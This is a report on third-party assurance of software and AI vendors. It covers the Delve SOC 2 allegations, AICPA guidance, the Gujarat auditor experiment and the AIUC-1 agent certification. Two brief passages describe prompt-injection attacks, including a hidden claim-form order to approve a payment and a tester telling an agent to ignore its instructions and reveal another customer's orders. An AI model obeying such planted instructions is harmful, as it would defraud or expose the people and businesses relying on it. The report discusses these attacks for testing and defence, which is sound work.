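All of this assumes that an auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of arranging SOC 2 reports for hundreds of companies without genuine audits. Delve sells software that helps companies collect evidence and prepare for SOC 2 and similar assessments. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023. It went through the investor Y Combinator's start-up programme and raised $32 million in July 2025. Its customers included AI companies such as Lovable, whose product writes software from plain-language instructions.

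Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, a newsletter from the business magazine *Inc*, that the accusations appeared on 18 March. The accuser, who uses the name DeepDelver, claims to work for a Delve customer and to have compared notes with people at other customers. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, traces the affair to an anonymous email sent to a few hundred customers after a leak in December 2025. Its sender warned that a public Google spreadsheet had exposed the customers' audit reports, and called the reports fraudulent.

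In the most serious allegation, DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote test procedures, conclusions and final reports before any independent auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that the auditors then signed them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related claim, that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. If true, this would invalidate a Type II report, because nobody can conclude that a control worked throughout a period before that period ends. IANS Research also describes allegations that reports marked controls as effective when evidence was missing for staff access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

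DeepDelver supports this by comparing 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and counts 493 of them as nearly identical. DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months used one of two audit firms. Delve had promoted its auditors as American, but DeepDelver calls them "certification mills" in India that operated through American shell companies.

The rest of the post is mostly about the evidence that customers gave the auditors. DeepDelver describes a website where the customer could accept ten ready-made risks, three invented security incidents and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. A public "trust page" listed the customer's security measures before the customer had done any work, including a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) that was never done. DeepDelver's company negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification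 and 200 hours of penetration testing included.

DeepDelver is anonymous and plainly hostile to Delve, and readers can't check the writer's motives. However, DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because correcting them would have taken a week. That admission gives this part of the account some credibility. A vendor's management is responsible for its own system description, so some customers would share responsibility if events happened as DeepDelver describes.

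### Delve's replies

Delve denied the allegations in three statements. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* argued that Delve could not have issued fake reports because it doesn't issue reports. Its software organises a customer's information, and licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final report. Customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, whose firms also worked with other software companies. Delve said similar wording was normal because customers adopt a standard set of controls, and that its minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit.

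In its second statement, Delve repeated the denial. To help customers whose own buyers were asking questions, it offered a free second audit, a free penetration test and, on request, a formal engagement letter from the auditor. It also moved its conversations with auditors into channels that customers could read. Delve described the replacement auditors as "AICPA-accredited", an odd claim, since the AICPA's ethics guidance gives "AICPA-approved" as an example of a misstated credential.

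Delve's third statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, conceded more than the first two and made stronger accusations. In it, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had halted any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The founders repeated this allegation in a video on 3 April, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

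The two sides agree on some of the facts. Kaushik identifies the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own, so its existence is not in dispute, though how it got out is. Delve accepts that it supplied pre-written board minutes. It also says customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors independently tested the controls. That could be innocent, because the customer's management is supposed to write the system description, but not if the draft already contained test results or an auditor's opinion, as DeepDelver alleges.

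Delve's argument about standard wording answers only part of the allegation about identical reports. Two companies can reasonably have the same control, such as a yearly access review, and describe it in the same words. But they are unlikely to have the same risks, and an auditor who examined each separately would probably have chosen somewhat different samples. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence than either side's statements, because they should record who tested what and when.

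### What is known since March

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", according to The Tech. That was an investor's decision and doesn't establish that any particular report was false. Sherry also reported that technology firms were distancing themselves from Delve. Delve's admission that it fell short is the strongest evidence against it so far, but Kaushik did not say how it fell short and continued to deny the central claims.

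Delve's customers had to respond before anyone could establish the facts. Two days after DeepDelver's post, Scape, a software company that had used Delve, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026). It told Scape's own customers that the company's security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. That may well be true. But a buyer wants a SOC 2 report so that it doesn't have to take the vendor's word for this, and it still has to if the auditor merely signed what somebody else wrote.

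The affair also affects buyers who never dealt with Delve, because an AI vendor or one of its suppliers might have received a report through Delve. A buyer with such a report could ask whether the vendor accepted the free second audit, who performed it and whether the new auditor found exceptions. The buyer could also compare the auditor's signature date with the end of the audit period, and check that the system description matches the product. These checks would be more likely to catch a careless report than a well-made false one.

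### Peer review and ties to software firms

The AICPA was worried about quick, cheap reports before DeepDelver's post. Its magazine published an article on promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports on 1 February 2026, more than six weeks earlier. In the later podcast, Pawlicki described software companies, without naming any, "allegedly promising clean opinions" and drafting standard reports for accountants who had done no work. She also said that most service companies hire credible firms and most accountants use such software properly. The AICPA owns the SOC brand and so has an interest in saying this, but nothing in the Delve allegations contradicts it.

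The AICPA's main instrument is peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect some of that firm's work. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted reviewers to risks in SOC 2 engagements, including that firms may not adapt their audits to each client. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer may not recognize a boilerplate report until they compare it with another.

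Peer reviewers should now ask how the firm uses outside software, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it tailors each engagement to the client. If the answers raise concern, the reviewer may choose several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with those of earlier years. Engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures do not meet professional standards, and the reviewer should class them as "nonconforming". The firm then risks a deficiency in its peer review report, and may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its finished work.

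This would have been a good test of the pattern DeepDelver alleges. If 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, any five of them would include at least four that matched. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of forthcoming reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 work. But peer review covers only firms that enrol in it. Pawlicki says that a CPA who signs fraudulent reports without enrolling, or anyone who signs reports while posing as a CPA, is breaking state law, and a peer reviewer would never see that person's work. A buyer can at least look up the signing firm's licence with the state and ask for its latest peer review report.

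The AICPA also published guidance, *Ethics Staff Insights* (13 April 2026), on common business arrangements between auditors and companies that sell compliance software, and on the threats these arrangements pose to auditors' independence and objectivity. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes the usual arrangement, in which a software company introduces its customers to an auditor, who then examines them. The auditor may have no tie to the customer but still depend on the software company for most of its work.

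Several terms in these contracts can threaten the auditor's independence:

- The auditor gets a large share of its clients from one software company, or works with it exclusively.
- The software company sets a deadline that takes no account of how much evidence the auditor needs.
- It sells the audit as part of a package and fixes the audit fee, or can change the fee on its own.
- It has a right to watch the audit or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.

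Other contract terms can prevent a proper examination even when the auditor wants to do one. They might require the auditor to pay for access to evidence, or forbid criticism of the software company so broadly that the auditor cannot tell the client about a problem. An auditor must safeguard against any significant threat, and must decline or stop the work if the safeguards are not enough. If a payment to or from the software company is in substance a referral fee, the auditor may have to disclose it to the client in writing.

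If the software company is responsible for part of what the auditor examines, the auditor must be independent of both companies. Separate AICPA revisions that clarify independence in attestation work took effect on 15 June 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Code of Professional Conduct*.

The guidance allows auditors to work with software companies, and mostly lists threats for the auditor to weigh. The buyer doesn't see the contracts between auditors and these companies, but it can ask the vendor who introduced the auditor, who set the fee and whether the audit came in a package. An honest vendor can answer these questions quickly. Under all of these rules, the vendor still pays for its own examination, and experiments on who pays the auditor suggest that this matters too.

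### The drafts of October and November 2026

In late October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the trust services criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop others and add requirements in neglected areas. The draft also includes new "points of focus" on AI. Some concern how a company governs its AI, monitors its models, looks after training data and discloses AI-generated output. Others concern prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the risks of automated decisions.

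Several of these would be useful to the insurer. Prompt manipulation is the risk that a customer could hide an instruction in a claim form, such as an order to approve the payment, and the assistant would obey it. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. With good model monitoring, the vendor might notice that a new version was refusing more valid claims. An auditor who examined the vendor's controls for these risks would address much more of what concerns the insurer than one who checked only passwords and backups.

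However, a point of focus is a prompt for the vendor and the auditor, not a requirement. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the existing guidance, a company's controls need not address every point if they meet the criterion in all material respects. If the AICPA keeps that approach, a vendor could receive a clean opinion under the new criteria without a specific control for every AI risk on the list. The buyer would have to check the body of the report for the relevant control and the auditor's test of it. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA is pursuing AI-specific assurance separately, through a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

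The other draft covers the criteria for describing a service company's system. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reported on 17 November that the AICPA was asking for comments on it. Changes to these criteria affect what a buyer can see, rather than what the auditor judges under the trust services criteria. The audit firm KPMG tells its clients that using AI to deliver a service, operate controls or develop software may affect their system descriptions as well as their risk assessments. For the insurer, the most valuable disclosures would be which model the assistant uses, who supplies it, what the assistant can do without a person's approval and how the vendor tells customers about a change of model. With those facts, a buyer could spot many of the mismatches between a report and its own use without asking the vendor.

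Comments on the October draft close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier. A vendor that waits and then has its auditor test all of 2028 would have no report under the new criteria to show the insurer until 2029.

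## An experiment on who pays the auditor

A vendor pays for its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 examination, and it usually chooses who carries them out. Some of the best evidence on whether this biases the results comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers changed who chose and paid the auditor for about half the factories in the study. They then had engineers remeasure the pollution to see whether the auditors were reporting it truthfully.

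### The old arrangement and the new one

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began to require heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

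Audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently reporting readings they hadn't taken. A very low price can be a warning sign for software buyers too, as the allegations against Delve suggest.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old arrangement. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

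- They assigned an audit firm at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the firm a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

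Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control plants without telling the auditors in advance.

### Reported and true readings

The legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit and placed 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The rechecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

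Across all the pollutants, 56% of the control group's readings were within the legal limits in the rechecks, but the auditors reported that about 85% were. The researchers treat the 29-percentage-point difference as false reports of compliance. On average, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread. For one common measure of water pollution, that gap would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

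Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5, and average underreporting fell by nearly 70%. Some auditors still slightly adjusted their results. They reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the rechecks found 14% in that range.

Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

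Pollution also fell at the plants with the new arrangement. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

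### How a stake in the sale can bias a review

An assessor who depends on a vendor can produce a flawed review without taking a bribe or falsifying a number. The table lists five ways the vendor's interest in a sale can affect a review and how the experiment dealt with each.

| Route | How it can bias a review | In the Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | The vendor hires a firm known to be lenient | Random assignment replaced the plant's choice |
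| Hope of repeat business | The assessor fears losing next year's contract | The plant could no longer rehire, dismiss or pay the auditor |
| Advisory work | The assessor sells the vendor other services, or reviews its own advice | No change: auditors advised plants on pollution control in both groups |
| Control of scope | The vendor keeps weak parts of the product out of the review | No change: regulations fixed the pollutants and the report's format |
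| Control over publication | The vendor edits or withholds bad findings | No change: audit reports went to the regulator in both groups |

The experiment changed both how assessors were chosen and whether they could hope for repeat business, and it added a higher fee, rechecks and a bonus for accuracy. It therefore can't show how much either of the first two changes mattered alone, or whether random assignment would have worked without rechecks. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency would win business despite the rechecks. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason to invent readings, whoever assigned the job.

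The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised their work there could be rechecked too.

Duflo and colleagues illustrate the hope of repeat business with a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, illustrate the conflict from advisory work with Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts,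 and ignored signs of fraud. They add that an assessor may own shares in an AI company or hope to work there later. An AI assessor might also clean a client's data or supply its risk-management tools before auditing that client. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed stressed the need to keep such "pre-audit" services separate from the audit.

Control over scope and publication may matter more in AI than it did in Gujarat. Auditors there misreported pollution even though the plant could not choose which pollutants they measured. AI vendors often help decide what the assessor examines and who sees the report, so they have more ways to influence the result.

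### From a pollution limit to an AI product

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has this conflict of interest, but they caution that their measured results may not apply to other industries. The problem they found probably applies to AI better than their solution does.

An auditor in Gujarat had to report a false number to please a plant, but an AI assessor may only need to be lenient. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could satisfy some ISO/IEC 42001 criteria with a tiny effort or an enormous one, and that the gap was big enough to "build a Walmart" in. An assessor who hopes for more work from the company can accept the tiny effort without breaking any rule. Such bias would also be harder to detect than a false report, because a second assessor who disagreed might just have a different opinion.

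Rechecks would work for some AI assessments. Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 old claims through version 3 of the insurer's claims assistant and reports that the assistant decided 92% of them correctly. A second tester could rerun 200 of those claims, chosen at random. The second score might differ slightly because the assistant's answers can vary, but a score of 75% would need an explanation. The vendor would have to keep version 3 available, and somebody would have to settle in advance which decisions were correct. It would be harder to recheck whether the vendor thought carefully enough about the harm its product could do.

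The Gujarat audits were also compulsory. A plant that failed to submit one risked closure, though roughly 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year. Many AI assessments are voluntary, so a vendor that disliked its assigned assessor could refuse the assessment or seek a different certificate. An honest report on an AI product also won't necessarily improve it. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. A software vendor may feel similar pressure only if buyers read the report and refuse to sign until the vendor fixes the problem.

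### The case for letting the vendor pay

There are good reasons for vendors to pay for assessments. One report can serve thousands of buyers, few of whom could afford their own. A contract with the vendor also gives the assessor access to material that other outsiders can't see, such as training data and monitoring records. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents the developers' case that outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, bring methods independent of its own and add expertise that it lacks. The forum's members are large AI developers with an interest in keeping control of these arrangements, but the benefits are real.

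Assessors do have trouble getting information. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that companies worry that sharing too much could expose trade secrets or put their systems at risk. However, companies sometimes cooperate with assessors they don't pay. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, has examined several models before release. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses which applies, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and keeps control of its methods and public reports. Developers can ask it to remove confidential information, but not unfavourable findings. These are SecureBio's own rules, but a buyer could ask whether a vendor's assessor follows similar ones.

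A good assessor may be unwilling to risk its reputation for one client. Duflo and colleagues found some support for this in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this was clearly not enough to keep reporting honest. Reputation also depends on customers being able to recognise good work, and Groves and colleagues find that companies have little evidence for judging the quality of AI assessors. A vendor that only wants a certificate to show buyers may not care about that quality anyway.

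An assessor who refuses the vendor's money may still not be fully independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined documents from 12 African AI evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others for computing power, funding or access to models were never more than partially independent. Free computing credits can also create this dependence if the provider can withdraw them. The study is evidence about who had control, but the researchers classified the projects themselves and did not measure whether dependence changed any findings.

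### Pooled funds and assigned assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to the Gujarat arrangement for general-purpose AI models. Large AI companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on such models into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors, set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference.

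This would address the choice of assessor and much of the assessor's hope of repeat business. But the proposal has no equivalent of the random rechecks or the accuracy bonus, and Gujarat's three-year limit on serving one plant had not kept auditors honest. The fund would also rely on money from the companies under review. If contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a harsh report. And a fund for makers of general-purpose models wouldn't cover a small vendor that builds a claims assistant on top of one.

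Governments could assess some AI systems themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Stein and others to use private auditors where the risk is low, the information is not very sensitive and many audits are needed. Most business software would probably fall into that group, so vendors would still pay for its assessment. A milder reform would let an outside body object to the vendor's choice of assessor, as the US government could in its housing settlement with Meta.

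Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want AI companies and their auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods before staff move between them. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors and revoke accreditation where necessary, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. When Congress created that board in 2002, it still let companies hire their own auditors. It also did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator had supported this. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of as of 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

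Other schemes address auditor independence differently. New York City's law on hiring tools has a legal test for it, while AIUC-1 certificates are tied to insurance, which gives an insurer a reason to care about the product's failures. Until the way auditors are paid changes, buyers can at least ask how the vendor chose its auditor. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) includes questions about the selection criteria, whether an independent party took part, and whether anyone publicly disclosed conflicts of interest.

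### The UK roadmap and professional standards

In its September 2025 roadmap, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three ways to improve assessors' work: certifying or registering individuals, certifying methods such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It chose to begin with individuals because the technical standards needed for the other two were still immature. It also promised a framework of the skills assessors need, work on what information they should receive, and £11 million for new assessment methods. None of these steps changes who chooses or pays the assessor.

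Professional standards could still help assessors resist pressure. Several of the 15 professionals and experts Groves and colleagues interviewed said clear outside standards support independence, because assessors can point to a published requirement instead of defending a personal judgement. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate specialisms, standards for particular industries and kinds of system, and a strong ethical culture. But they warn that certifying assessors won't solve every problem. Their interviewees also disagreed about who should write the standards, and people from several organisations suggested their own organisation.

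The Gujarat results are a reason for caution here. Auditors already had degrees, certificates and limits on how long they could serve a client, yet misreporting was common. When the researchers changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked, some of the same firms reported more truthfully, so lack of qualifications was evidently not the main problem. But the regulator had given most audit reports only a cursory review, so the experiment doesn't show what professional rules could achieve with serious enforcement.

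Britain is at an earlier stage. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, is working on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The consortium has an initial term of one year, and its members include the national accreditation body and the British Standards Institution, which sells tests of algorithms and datasets. techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, said in *One year on* (September 2026) that the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

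In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountants' body's head of technology policy, says that assessors can already apply an international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, to AI, though people disagree about whether it is sufficient.

The National Physical Laboratory's new Centre for AI Measurement may be more useful for addressing the problem of vendors paying their assessors. The laboratory wants AI tests to be consistent and able to withstand scrutiny. If a second laboratory could repeat the tests and get similar results, an outside body could recheck a random sample of vendor-paid assessments, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

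## AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little human supervision, for example by changing a booking or sending a payment. An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a vendor's agent, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the vendor's management and a SOC 2 report to its controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wrote the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance against the agents' failures. The insurance is unusual because it could make AIUC pay for its own mistakes as an assessor.

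Fortune (2025) reported AIUC's launch in July 2025. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was the first product hire at Anthropic. Another founder, Rajiv Dattani, led insurance work at the consultancy McKinsey and then helped run METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reinsurance News quotes AIUC calling its standard a "SOC-2 for AI agents" and saying it is meant to speed up adoption by large companies. The certificate is therefore partly a sales aid, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the makers of a customer-service agent, mentions a badge that certified companies can put in website footers and sales material.

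### Six domains, an audit and a set of attacks

AIUC-1 groups its requirements into six domains:

- **Data and privacy:** the vendor's data policies, access controls, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training on users' information.
- **Security:** protection against intruders and against people who try to manipulate the agent with hidden or hostile instructions.
- **Safety:** harmful answers, and answers on subjects outside the agent's job.
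- **Reliability:** invented facts and unauthorised "tool calls", in which an agent operates another program, such as a payment system.
- **Accountability:** named owners, formal approvals, plans for AI failures and checks on suppliers.
- **Society:** misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or in ways that threaten national security.

LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to the audit firm Sensiba, so the number can change, and two vendors with AIUC-1 certificates may have met slightly different requirements. Some requirements are optional, and a buyer has to find out which of these the vendor took on. Others are mandatory, including all seven in the data and privacy domain, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

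The evidence comes from an audit and from technical tests. Sensiba says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The British Standards Institution, which also audits for the scheme, describes its part in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. That sounds more like an ordinary management audit, so a buyer should ask what the auditor examined.

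The technical tests put the agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. A tester might tell a customer-service agent to ignore its instructions and list another customer's orders, then try again with the request hidden in a document. This testing is a large improvement on SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, since a vendor can satisfy both without anyone attacking the product.

However, the tests don't cover every requirement. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains, where much depends on judgement. He advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind those two domains.

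The process starts with scoping, which determines which agents to assess. The Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry group that helped develop the standard, says the process takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the technical tests must be repeated at least every three months to keep it valid. The vendor also receives an audit report that includes the test results. The buyer should ask for that report and for the results of the latest quarterly retest, which the annual certificate can't reflect.

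### Who does what

AIUC has far more jobs than the organisations behind the other certificates.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writes and updates the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Accredits the auditors | AIUC |
| Decides which agent to submit | The vendor |
| Chooses the auditor | The vendor |
| Finds gaps and helps the vendor close them | AIUC |
| Reviews evidence and writes the audit report | The auditor |
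| Tests the agent, then retests it every quarter | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Sells insurance for AI agents | AIUC |

Sources disagree about the second row. An unofficial wiki page, *AIUC-1*, describes the audit firm Schellman as "ANAB-accredited" for this work, which would mean an outside body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, had checked the firm's competence to audit against AIUC-1. Zeltser writes that AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Schellman's announcement (2026) supports him, since it mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO/IEC 42001 and calls the firm an "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1. The wiki page probably confuses the ANAB accreditation with the AIUC-1 authorization.

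Sensiba also has ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Its AIUC-1 accreditation was provisional at first, and Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited assessor. In an AIUC-1 announcement, "accredited auditor" means that AIUC approved the firm. AIUC is not an independent accreditation body, because it needs those firms to process its own certificates, though it may still choose them carefully.

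AIUC also departs from normal practice by helping vendors close gaps. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team assesses what a vendor lacks and helps fix it. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving this kind of help, but the standard doesn't apply to AIUC-1. The help may well make agents safer, but it also means that AIUC tests agents it helped prepare.

The quarterly retests are less independent than the rechecks in Gujarat, because AIUC also runs the original tests. They can show that an agent has changed but are much less likely to show that the original tests were too easy.

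### UiPath's three certified products

UiPath, which sells office automation software, received its certificate on 9 March 2026, according to *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, a guide to preparing for the audit. State of AI lists three products in the certificate's scope: Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot. It reports that the audit covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios across these products and that Schellman took part. State of AI is a secondary source, so a buyer should check these details against the certificate and the audit report.

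The list of three products shows a buyer that UiPath's other products are outside it. It doesn't fully describe an agent, though, because customers use UiPath's tools to build their own agents, with their own data, connections and instructions. Nobody could have tested in March an agent that a customer built in October. An even split of the scenarios would give each product about 670, but a buyer that only wants Autopilot should ask how many involved Autopilot and what the testers tried to make it do.

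The certificate should run until March 2027, with retests due by about 9 June, 9 September and 9 December 2026. A company that buys the software in mid-December could ask for results only days old, whereas results from a yearly audit would usually be older.

Other vendors' announcements vary in how much they reveal about what was certified. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, names its Field Agents as the certified product. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine calls itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified, but a platform may contain many agents. KPMG announced a certified "AI capability". A buyer would need the scope in the audit report to know whether any of these certificates applied to a particular agent.

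### The vendor's choice of agent and auditor

Zeltser's first criticism is that the standard contains no definition of an AI agent. Each vendor can therefore apply the term as it likes and submit whichever agent it prefers. The vendor can also choose which tools, data flows and deployment setting the assessment covers. He warns that a vague scope, such as "the agent" with no further details, usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.

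A vendor could exploit this by submitting its simplest agent and putting the badge on a page that advertises all of them. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest ones. That would prevent the worst abuses, but it is a typical practice rather than a requirement, and the agent the vendor considers riskiest may not be the one the buyer wants.

AIUC introduced a scoping questionnaire in early 2026, according to the wiki, and published scoping guidance in July, after Zeltser's article. A vendor that completed the questionnaire should be able to show buyers its answers. But a certificate issued in June 2026 could remain valid until June 2027 with a scope the vendor set before the guidance existed. Better guidance also can't ensure that a vendor's certified agent matches every customer's version of it.

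Zeltser's second criticism is that the vendor picks its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and he fears they will make the same promises of "fast and easy" work that worried the AICPA about SOC 2. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than in SOC 2. The vendor can choose a lenient auditor to read its policies and logs, but it can't choose who attacks the agent, because AIUC always runs those tests. The choice of auditor matters most for the requirements that a vendor can meet with documents.

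The third criticism, which Zeltser considers the most important, is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC gains customers when vendors find the standard achievable, and it gains more when they pass. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

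AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The scheme's consortium of security executives grew from more than 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250 later that year. Many of them work for companies that buy AI agents, so they have good reason to want strict requirements. Their involvement could restrain AIUC when it writes the standard, but is less likely to do so when it decides whether a particular customer's agent has passed.

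### Whether insurance keeps AIUC honest

AIUC's founders reply to the third criticism that AIUC will lose money if it certifies and insures an unsafe agent that then fails. By contrast, the credit-rating agencies didn't have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond collapsed, and most auditors and certifiers don't insure what they assess. This is a good point, but its strength depends on the terms of the insurance.

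As a made-up example, suppose a vendor would pay AIUC $60,000 a year for certification and $40,000 for insurance that pays $2 million if the agent causes a serious loss. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of causing one in any year. AIUC would collect $100,000 and expect to pay out $200,000, so it should refuse the agent or insist on repairs.

If the chance of a loss were 2%, AIUC could expect to pay out only $40,000 and would profit from certifying the agent. A buyer might still find a 2% yearly chance of disaster unacceptable, especially if it could lose $10 million, five times what the policy pays. AIUC has an incentive to avoid agents that are unprofitable to insure, but some of the agents it can insure profitably will be too risky for a given buyer.

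The calculation also changes if AIUC doesn't bear the whole loss. Companies that sell insurance often pass most of the risk, and most of the premium, to other insurers. If AIUC passed on 90% of both for the agent with a 10% chance of a loss, it would keep the $60,000 certification fee and $4,000 of the premium, and could expect to pay out $20,000. Certifying the dangerous agent would then be profitable. The other insurers would eventually notice their losses and object, but that could take years, and buyers would be relying on the certificate in the meantime.

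AIUC could also protect itself without being strict about certificates. It could certify a doubtful agent and then charge a high premium, set a low coverage limit or exclude the most likely kind of failure. The founders' argument is weakest for a certified agent that AIUC doesn't insure, since a failure would damage only AIUC's reputation.

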